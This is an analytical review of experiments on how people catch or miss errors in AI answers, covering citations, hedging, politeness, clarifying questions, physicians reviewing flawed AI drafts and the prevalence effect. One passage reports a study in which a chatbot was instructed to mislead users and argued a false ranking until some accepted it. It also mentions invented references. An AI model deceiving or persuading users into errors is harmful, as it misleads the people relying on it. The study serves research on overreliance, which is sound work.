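When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those without links. The people who opened links chose to do so and may have been more careful to begin with. They were still usually wrong, although most of the pages were accurate and the questions were simple ones about populations and animals. Clinical guidelines are much harder for patients to read than pages like these.

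In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) studied how citations affect trust. Each of the 303 participants typed ten questions of their own, which ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. Depending on the participant's group, each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw pages that were chosen at random from those for other participants' questions.

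On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their trust in answers without citations at 7.7 on average, compared with 8.1 for answers with one citation and 8.2 for those with five. Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were irrelevant, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 points. They say that even random citations increased trust, but a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

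It is puzzling that people gave lower ratings to answers with irrelevant citations. Each citation appeared only as a number in brackets, and people had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations, so for the rest they could not have known whether the citation was relevant. The groups may just have differed in how generously they rated. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences between groups look more reliable than they are.

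People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or lost trust because of what they saw. Those who looked at an irrelevant citation did not rate the chatbot's later answers any lower. They apparently treated it as a fault in one answer rather than a reason to distrust the chatbot.

The participants only rated their trust, and the researchers did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so the experiment did not measure sensitivity. Together with the findings on links, it suggests that sources mainly help the minority who open them, while making the answer look slightly more trustworthy to the rest.

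### Expressions of doubt

Chatbot answers can also include statements of confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the wording of these statements has a very large effect on whether people rely on the answer. In the experiment, people decided whether to use a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves.

| How the answer began | Used the model's answer |
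|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase, so the smaller differences may mean little. The gap between 4% and 92% is far too large to be chance, and it helps explain why a model that sounds sure of everything would cause trouble. Even when an answer began with no claim of confidence, two-thirds of people looked no further.

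Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people had less confidence in it, relied less on its wrong answers, and answered more questions correctly.

The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a system that is right more often. If a phrase expressing doubt makes people reject more answers, both right and wrong, it will raise their accuracy when most answers are wrong and lower it when most are right. The long-term benefit depends on whether the model expresses doubt about the answers that are wrong.

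Suppose a model hedges on half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. A patient who knows no medicine but accepts every confident answer and rejects every hedged one would accept 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The patient's sensitivity would be about 1.3, far higher than any in the tables above, and would come entirely from the model's hedging. If the model also hedged on half of its right answers, the patient's sensitivity would be zero.

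Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how confident people were in language models' answers, after reading the models' explanations, with how confident the models were internally. As a measure of internal confidence, they used the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were. People's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

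The researchers then worded each explanation to match the model's internal confidence, so that it sounded unsure when the probability was low. For all three models they tested, people's confidence came closer to the models' actual accuracy. People also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, measured on the same kind of 0-to-1 score that Schneiders and colleagues used for recognising lawyers' advice. They were still generally worse at this than the models' own probabilities.

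Matching the wording to the model's confidence is the most promising feature discussed here for people who can't judge the content, because it gives them information they couldn't have worked out themselves. It works only if the model's confidence tends to be lower where it is more likely to be wrong. If its confidence were as high for wrong answers about a rare disease as for right answers about a common one, matched wording would sound equally confident about both. Developers would also have to counteract training ratings that reward confident-sounding answers.

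### Politeness

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin tried to vary only the tone of the AI's answers. They gave 196 students a difficult quiz of 30 questions, each with four options. Of these students, 68 had a chatbot with a neutral tone, 52 had one that used polite phrases such as "with respect", and 76 had no help. The chatbot was wrong on nine questions, and each wrong answer was one of the four options. After every question, students learned whether they had chosen correctly.

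Pak and colleagues report that students using the polite chatbot had slightly higher sensitivity and a more cautious response bias. They report that students accepted 64% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, compared with 62% and 20% for the polite chatbot. But these rates do not fit the quiz scores. Students with the polite chatbot scored 69%, but at the reported rates they could have scored at most 67%, even if they had chosen correctly every time they rejected a wrong answer.

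The figures do fit if they are shares of all 30 questions, which is also how a note in the paper describes them. We can then divide by the 70% of questions on which the chatbot was right and the 30% on which it was wrong:

| Chatbot | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91% | 83% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Polite | 89% | 67% | 0.8 | −0.8 |

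On this reading, politeness helped more than the paper suggests, since students accepted 16 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and almost as many of the right ones. But both groups were strongly inclined to accept the chatbot's answers, whereas the paper describes them as slightly cautious.

It is less clear that politeness was responsible, because the researchers had chatbots rewrite the neutral answers in a polite style, and this sometimes changed more than the tone. One question was who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The neutral wrong answer credited an invented Italian immigrant and told his story confidently. The polite version ended by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which comes close to inviting readers to doubt it.

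Students with the polite chatbot also found the quiz more mentally demanding (4.7 against 3.8 on the workload scale), although they did not trust the chatbot significantly less. Pak and colleagues think the polite wording may have made them pay more attention, possibly because it was unusual. If so, the effect could fade as people got used to it. Formal phrases like "with respect" are also different from compliments, so the finding is no reason to expect friendliness in general to protect people. Jones and colleagues found that compliments went together with successful persuasion.

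### Clarifying questions

Chatbots increasingly ask for more information before they answer. This could solve one of the problems Bean and colleagues found, which was that users left out symptoms the model needed. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how these questions affect the way people read the answer.

The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences and got a recommendation that followed their answers. For each person, one recommendation met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but someone who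 preferred to install it themselves might be recommended a lock suited to self-installation that took two weeks to arrive.

| | Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 0.66 | −0.38 |

The questions barely changed sensitivity but made people more willing to accept recommendations. Some of that shift was sensible, because people who had not stated their preferences got options chosen at random. They had more reason to ask for changes, and they asked more often. The extra acceptance of faulty recommendations is harder to justify, since people could have checked them against the requirements.

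People also read recommendations less carefully if the assistant had asked questions, spending an average of 55 seconds on each, compared with 81 seconds if it had not. The gap was similar for recommendations without errors. People who had been asked questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. Despite the difference in behaviour, ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

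The evidence that questions made people overlook errors is weaker than it looks from the acceptance figures. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph that contained the error, people left it unchanged in 66% of cases after questions and 57% without them, a difference that could be chance. People also described the error in writing less often after questions (30%, compared with 38% without them), but that difference could be chance too.

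A comparison within the group that answered questions is more convincing. People accepted the whole recommendation 60% of the time when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time when it concerned the topic the assistant had not asked about. They described the error 23% and 37% of the time, respectively. People may have felt that a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or may have looked less closely at a paragraph that reflected their own choice. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every answer also shaped the recommendation.

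Zheng and colleagues also collected some of the rare evidence on skepticism. At the end, they explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it at the time. When participants said they had noticed the specific error, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases. The figure was 90% when they said they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92% when they said they had noticed nothing. Hindsight may have distorted these memories, but the results suggest that a vague suspicion helps very little unless the person finds out what is wrong.

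A careful reader could find all of these errors by comparing the recommendation with a short list. A patient has no such list when a chatbot asks about their symptoms, as a doctor would. The questions may well lead to better advice. But they will also make the advice seem to fit the patient's own case, so a mistake about something the patient has just discussed could be especially easy to accept.

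## Trials in which physicians work with flawed AI advice

Unlike most patients, physicians have years of training that can help them recognize a wrong answer from AI. Hospitals rely on that training when they ask physicians to check documents drafted by a language model. In experiments, physicians have caught some of the errors but missed many that they probably knew enough to correct.

### Drafted replies to patients

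Primary care physicians receive almost 50 electronic messages a day from patients, and software can now draft the replies. Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes an experiment, published in 2025, in which they and their colleagues tested whether physicians correct such drafts. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each one before "sending" it.

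Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelt the name of a drug, and another gave out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment.

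According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct a given error adequately. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine sent a given faulty draft unchanged.

These figures also imply that, for every error, at least four physicians edited the draft and still left the mistake in it. A hospital therefore can't take an edit as proof that someone has checked the medical content. (In live hospital pilots, clinicians have made little use of drafts and nearly always needed to edit them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.)

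Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use. Only one of the 20 had corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who agreed had sent a patient a faulty reply. Their opinion is understandable, because most of the drafts were fine and someone who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to worry about it. But this makes surveying users a poor way to find out whether a drafting tool is safe. The full survey results in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* also show that 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy but only 70% agreed that they were accurate, so at least four physicians trusted drafts that they would not call accurate.

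### Why the physicians missed the errors

Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the worst of these mistakes, since primary care physicians learn to recognise ketoacidosis and blood clots, though a few may not have known the latest vaccination advice. Biro and Ratwani suggest automation bias and complacency as causes, along with two more general tendencies. One is confirmation bias, in which people interpret information as agreeing with what they already believe. The other is functional fixedness, which here means that a physician given one likely diagnosis finds it harder to think of others.

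The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations, but the order of the drafts could help. Complacency should build up over a run of good drafts, so complacency would be a poor explanation if physicians missed as many errors near the start as near the end. Functional fixedness, by contrast, could affect even the first draft.

A bigger gap is that nobody answered the same messages without a draft. Some of the 15 physicians who let the ketoacidosis reply through might also have missed the signs in the original message, especially if they were reading quickly. If five of the 20 would have missed them anyway, the draft caused ten of the misses, but if 12 would have, it caused three. The experiment shows that physicians often fail to remove an error when they review a draft, but not how much worse the replies were than those they would have written without one.

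The error rate, four in 18, was probably also higher than in real use, so physicians might catch a smaller share of errors in practice.

### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

Physicians may skim when they reply to routine messages, but diagnosis gets more of their attention. Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in the weaknesses of AI check its diagnostic suggestions carefully. They ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

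Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use ordinary reference materials and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly selected half of the physicians. The other half saw the recommendations unaltered.

In *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), three physicians marked participants' answers without knowing which group each came from. The marks covered more than the final diagnosis. Participants had to propose three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and name up to three next steps.

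| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the cases in the second column contained no error. If the physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, the unadjusted difference of 11.6 points in the reasoning score becomes about 23 points on the three altered cases. The same calculation gives a difference of about 29 points for the top diagnosis.

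About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only those participants, their reasoning scores on the altered cases fell by about 33 points. The similar share in both groups is a small sign that the errors did not discourage people from using ChatGPT.

The course did not fully protect physicians from flawed AI advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

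Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. The published scores therefore don't show how much of the difference came from good advice helping and how much from the planted errors doing harm. If physicians working without AI would have scored 73%, the flawed recommendations left them no worse off overall, and the main result is that good advice helps. If they would have scored 85%, good advice added nothing and the planted errors caused the whole difference.

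### Whether the bias is towards machines

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague also misleads physicians, so the trial does not isolate a bias towards machines. They are right, because a physician who would have believed the same false statement from a senior colleague has shown no preference for machines.

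To settle the matter, researchers would need to give the same recommendations to two more groups of physicians, one with the planted errors and one without, and tell both groups that a colleague wrote them. They could then compare how much the errors lower scores under each label. For example, if an error lowers scores by 23 points when attributed to ChatGPT and by 20 when attributed to a colleague, only 3 points of the drop are due to the ChatGPT label. A fifth group with no advice would provide the missing baseline.

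The researchers would also have to tell participants that the colleague and ChatGPT had equally good records. Otherwise, physicians might follow ChatGPT more often because they thought it was more accurate, which could be sensible. Because the text would be identical, the comparison would test only the effect of what physicians believe about the source. If errors are persuasive because language models write fluently, they would be just as persuasive under a colleague's name, so testing that explanation would require flawed advice that a colleague had really written.

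Such a trial would need about four times as many physicians, or roughly 176, to match the precision of the original result if each physician saw only one kind of advice. This is because a difference between two differences is harder to estimate than a single difference.

The objection matters less for patients, who are no better off if their doctor's mistake came from ordinary deference. It matters more for the choice of remedy. If physicians are too ready to believe machines in particular, warnings about AI might help. If they are too ready to believe any plausible colleague, they may need something that makes them form their own view first. (Researchers have since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

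### Dermatology questions with cited sources

Chanda and colleagues recorded physicians' own answers before showing them the advice, which neither of the other experiments did. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries and worked in dermatology, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They then saw the answer chosen by CORA, a language model system that looks up passages in clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook before answering. CORA showed only its chosen option and the passages it cited, without an argument. The physicians had to say whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

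Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and only one got worse. The published counts are detailed enough to show where the gains and losses came from:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
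| Total | | 736 | 608 |

Physicians followed correct advice 110 out of 171 times (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice 31 out of 48 times (64.6%). These rates give a sensitivity of about 0.7, which means the physicians could distinguish right advice from wrong to some extent, and a response bias close to zero, which means they did not lean towards accepting or rejecting advice.

Chanda and colleagues count 23 right answers that physicians changed to wrong ones after seeing CORA's advice. In six of those cases, CORA had chosen the same right answer as the physician, so its choice can hardly have caused the error. These six changes may have been slips, or the passages may have confused the physicians.

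The table also suggests that expertise is a limited safeguard, partly because reviewers are less reliable on the questions the AI gets wrong. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. They gave up a right answer in 17 and had been wrong from the start in the other 44. Their first answers were right 73% of the time when CORA was right but only 52% of the time when it was wrong, presumably because some questions were hard for both.

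The experiment is too small to show whether the most experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice.

### Passages that seemed to support a wrong answer

The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought a cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | No passage seemed to support it | At least one did |
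|---|---|---|
| Correct-advice uptake | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Wrong-advice resistance | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| Sensitivity | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Response bias | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but almost never when no passage seemed to support it. The last two rows suggest that this was mainly a change in response bias. Physicians leaned strongly towards accepting answers that seemed supported and rejecting those that didn't. Sensitivity was also lower for supported answers, but that could be chance because there were so few decisions.

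The resistance figures come from 25 and 23 decisions. The researchers' 95% range is 79% to 100% for the first figure and 17% to 53% for the second. The ranges don't overlap, so a real difference is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

It is also unclear what caused the difference, because the physicians decided for themselves whether a passage was supportive. A physician who had guessed the first answer might be more likely to find CORA's passage persuasive and switch than one who was sure of the same answer. The rating would then reflect how ready the physician already was to change their mind. Physicians often disagreed about the same passage, which suggests that the ratings depended partly on the reader.

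Researchers would have to assign apparent support at random to find out whether it changes people's minds. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages merely on the same topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. The condition without passages would also show how much of the rise in accuracy came from the citations. Another group should simply answer the questions twice, because some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

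Paying attention to the citations was reasonable. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when most did not. But a cited passage can be accurate and relevant without settling the question. For instance, a textbook paragraph might accurately describe one form of rosacea but give no evidence that this patient has that form rather than another.

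The setting was unusually favourable to checking in one respect. The dermatologists had to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, whereas members of the public in the experiment by Kim and colleagues seldom opened the links. Even after looking at the evidence, the dermatologists sometimes thought it supported a wrong answer.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

Physicians resisted 23 of the 25 wrong answers that seemed to have no support (92%), but the same caution led them to reject 33 of the 50 correct ones. Even among these answers, CORA was right and the physician wrong twice as often as the reverse. Always switching to CORA's answer would have corrected 50 mistakes and lost 25 right answers, a net gain of 25. The physicians corrected 17 mistakes and lost two right answers, a net gain of 15.

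Over all 736 decisions, CORA was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the physicians who had its help, so their reliance fails the test that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Of the 128 wrong final answers, 61 came from rejecting correct advice and 17 from giving in to wrong advice. A wrong answer that a physician accepts can still be more dangerous than the average mistake, but the harm can't be measured from exam-style questions.

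CORA's language model, Llama 4 Scout, is also far behind the best systems of 2026. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right on 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians were right on 36.1%, even though they could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

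These percentages limit how often a physician could be right to overrule the AI. In 1,000 of the very hard cases, the AI would be wrong in 168 and the physicians right in 361. In the best case for overruling it, the physicians would be right in all 168 cases the AI gets wrong. Their other 193 right answers would then be in cases the AI also gets right, leaving 639 cases in which the AI is right and the physician wrong. A physician who always overruled the AI when they disagreed would therefore lose at least 3.8 right diagnoses for every wrong one avoided. For the emergency cases, the ratio is at least 2.7.

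Accepting a wrong AI diagnosis is probably not much worse than rejecting a right one, because a physician who rejects the right diagnosis will usually settle on a wrong one, which may be just as harmful.

The comparison favors the AI in some ways. Specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that neither took part. The journal's cases are also far harder than those most physicians normally see, though the emergency cases were closer to routine work. GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the very hard cases, so Microsoft's coordination of several agents is not the main reason for the result. A physician with an ordinary language model therefore has access to much of this ability.

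Microsoft compared physicians with AI but didn't test physicians using the AI's advice, so its figures don't measure how many of the system's mistakes they would catch. The evidence does indicate that physicians who distrusted the AI in general would reject many correct answers. A physician needs a reason to doubt the particular answer, and one of the best sources of such reasons is contact with the patient, which written cases leave out. In a clinic, the physician can examine the patient and may know their history, so they may have information that the AI never received.

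## How reviewers find errors and which they miss

Reviewers can find some errors by reading the text alone, but to find others they must go back to the original request, consult an outside source, or know enough about the subject to notice what is missing. A physician who has examined the patient can also catch mistakes that a colleague who only reads the advice would miss.

### Four errors in one answer

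Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his mother takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has had back pain for a week, and can't swallow tablets. He asks what he can give her. The chatbot recommends two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, with a limit of 3 grams in 24 hours. It adds that regular paracetamol has no effect on warfarin, and that she should see a doctor if the pain lasts more than six weeks.

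| Error | What a reviewer needs | In this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The text alone | Eight 500 mg tablets contain 4 grams, more than the answer's own limit |
| Broken requirement | The original request | The mother can't swallow tablets |
| False fact | An outside source | Taking paracetamol every day for a long time can strengthen warfarin's effect and raise the risk of bleeding |
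| Omission | Expert knowledge | Numbness between the legs or trouble urinating would be an emergency, because something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine |

The son could find the first two errors by reading carefully. He could find the third if he thought to look up the two drugs together. Nothing in the answer would lead him to the fourth, but a doctor would probably notice it at once, because doctors ask about those symptoms when someone has back pain. If the son had asked for a list of warning signs, he could have noticed himself that the answer didn't include one.

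Invented references belong with false facts, since a reader has to search for the source to learn that it doesn't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of four large collections of papers, describes how such references have entered the scientific record. The researchers who cited them, at least, must not have checked them.

Omissions may be common as well as hard to see. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% in AI-written clinical notes.

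### Broken requirements and false facts

Zheng and colleagues compared two of these kinds of error in a pilot for their experiment on clarifying questions. Each of 21 people read one sound recommendation, one that broke a stated requirement, and one that contradicted its source. Six people found the broken requirement, and one found the contradiction.

One would expect that order, but 21 people are too few to establish it. The 95% range is 11% to 52% for the broken requirement and 0.1% to 24% for the false fact. Because the same people judged both, the useful comparison is among those who found only one of the two errors. Either five people did, all of whom found the broken requirement, or seven did, six of whom found it. If both errors were equally easy to find, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time in the first case and 13% in the second. Different examples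 might also have reversed the result, since some false facts are obvious and some requirements are easy to forget.

Zheng and colleagues then left false facts out of the main experiment because they feared too few people would catch them to show any difference between groups. This was sensible for their purpose, but their acceptance rates may understate how often people accept errors that can only be caught by checking an outside source.

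*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that paid online raters were less likely than experts to notice factual errors and inconsistencies in AI text. The gap widened when the text was more assertive. The experts were the paper's own authors, who knew what they were looking for.

### How careful users worked

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what 77 people did while they worked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to mislead them. The three tasks called for different kinds of checking:

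- Ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, which people had to judge by common sense. The chatbot defended a false ranking.
- Summarising a 700-word scientific article, which people could compare with the chatbot's summary. The researchers planted 11 errors.
- Planning a trip to Copenhagen, for which people could search the web. The researchers planted 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices.

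People had 15 minutes for each task. A browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting. Liu and colleagues cut these logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups linked to unusually good or bad performance.

In the summary and trip tasks, some people spent some time near the start only scrolling and pausing on the task page. This pattern never appeared in the groups that relied most on the chatbot's errors. Several of the careful users said they had formed their own outline or idea before turning to the chatbot. Designs that make people answer first are meant to create this habit.

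On the trip task, people who kept many of the errors also copied more, typically copying or pasting five or six times a minute. They often moved whole paragraphs and left them unedited. People who kept few errors copied or pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text afterwards. In the ranking task, the heaviest users of the chatbot switched back to its answer for each item, while more independent users read its answer first and then ranked the items themselves.

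Another group of nine people did badly on the ranking task even though they paused for a long time and then typed follow-up questions to the chatbot. One person pointed out that there is no air on the moon. But the chatbot had instructions to justify its false ranking, and one participant reported that "it convinced me". In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, these people were skeptical and attempted verification, but they checked the answer with the same source that had given it.

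The careful habits may not have caused the better results, since people who read the task first may have been more motivated. The link with copying is also partly built into the measure. Liu and colleagues scored the summary and trip tasks by counting the planted errors left in the final answer, so someone who pasted less text would carry over fewer errors even without noticing any.

### Checks that could not reveal the error

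Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed the checking process more closely. They asked 36 people who knew some Python, a programming language, to complete short tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks the code passed the automatic tests but contained a hidden defect. All participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with usable results.

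| What the participant did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by another route |

Far more people failed because their checks were unrelated to the defect than because they did no checking. In one task, the program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero, but a person would only try that if they thought refunds might be a problem.

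The son with the paracetamol question could easily make the same mistake. If he looked up the usual adult dose, he would find that eight tablets a day is within the normal limit, and he might then trust the whole answer without having checked anything about warfarin.

Participants rarely realized that their checks had been inadequate. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed or failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Knowledge seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into the repair.

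Extra reading time may not help people tell text with errors from text without them. In *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) showed readers AI-written passages at different speeds. Those who read at 100 words a minute reported more of the inconsistencies than those who read at 600, but this was because they were more willing to report a problem, and their sensitivity was no higher. In a separate experiment, telling readers that a human or an AI had written the passage made no significant difference to how many inconsistencies they found.

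### The prevalence effect

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It is known from research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport security staff.

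*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell whether a target was present (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in response bias, so the true average shift may be somewhat smaller.

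A reviewer can miss more errors without becoming worse at recognising them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 reads 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. With no bias toward accepting or objecting, the reviewer would miss 16% of the wrong answers and object to 16% of the right ones, or about 3 missed errors and 156 false alarms. If the reviewer wants somewhat stronger evidence before objecting, the rates become 31% and 7%, or about 6 missed errors and 65 false alarms. The reviewer now makes fewer than half as many mistakes in total, but whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the three extra missed errors cause.

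Some researchers put more weight on attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. They attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter sessions would help reviewers more than being told to be more suspicious.

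### Whether it applies to AI text

Errors in AI text are becoming rarer as models improve, so it is important to know whether its readers show the same effect. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by varying how often AI text is wrong and counting the errors people catch.

The nearest evidence comes from the programming experiment, though it concerns how recently people had seen a failure, not how common failures are. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The difference is large, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the two groups faced partly different tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

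A larger experiment did vary the error rate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people an AI that failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of diagram-drawing tasks. People who saw more errors were less willing to use it. The researchers did not measure whether those who saw few errors became worse at noticing them.

Results from visual search may not carry over to medical advice. Someone searching bags knows what a weapon looks like, while a reader of medical advice doesn't know what form a mistake will take. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which readers of medical advice seldom do. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, because people broaden their idea of a category as examples of it become scarce. A reader who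 goes a long time without seeing a serious error might likewise start to object to trivial ones.

On the other hand, as the cost-benefit account of checking implies, a reviewer has good reason to check less when errors are rarer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking would minimise the total time spent, including the time needed to deal with errors that get through:

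Checking time = k × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = k ÷ (c − r)

Here q is the share of drafts that contain an error, k is the average time to find an existing error, r is the time to repair it, and c is the time lost if nobody finds it. When q is below q₀, checking isn't worthwhile at all. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes for k, 10 for r and 600 for c, which makes q₀ about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Errors passed per 1,000 drafts |
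|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the share of errors this reviewer misses rises fivefold, so the same number get through. A rising miss rate therefore doesn't prove that people are being careless or that more harm is occurring. However, the improved AI has made the work faster without making it safer.

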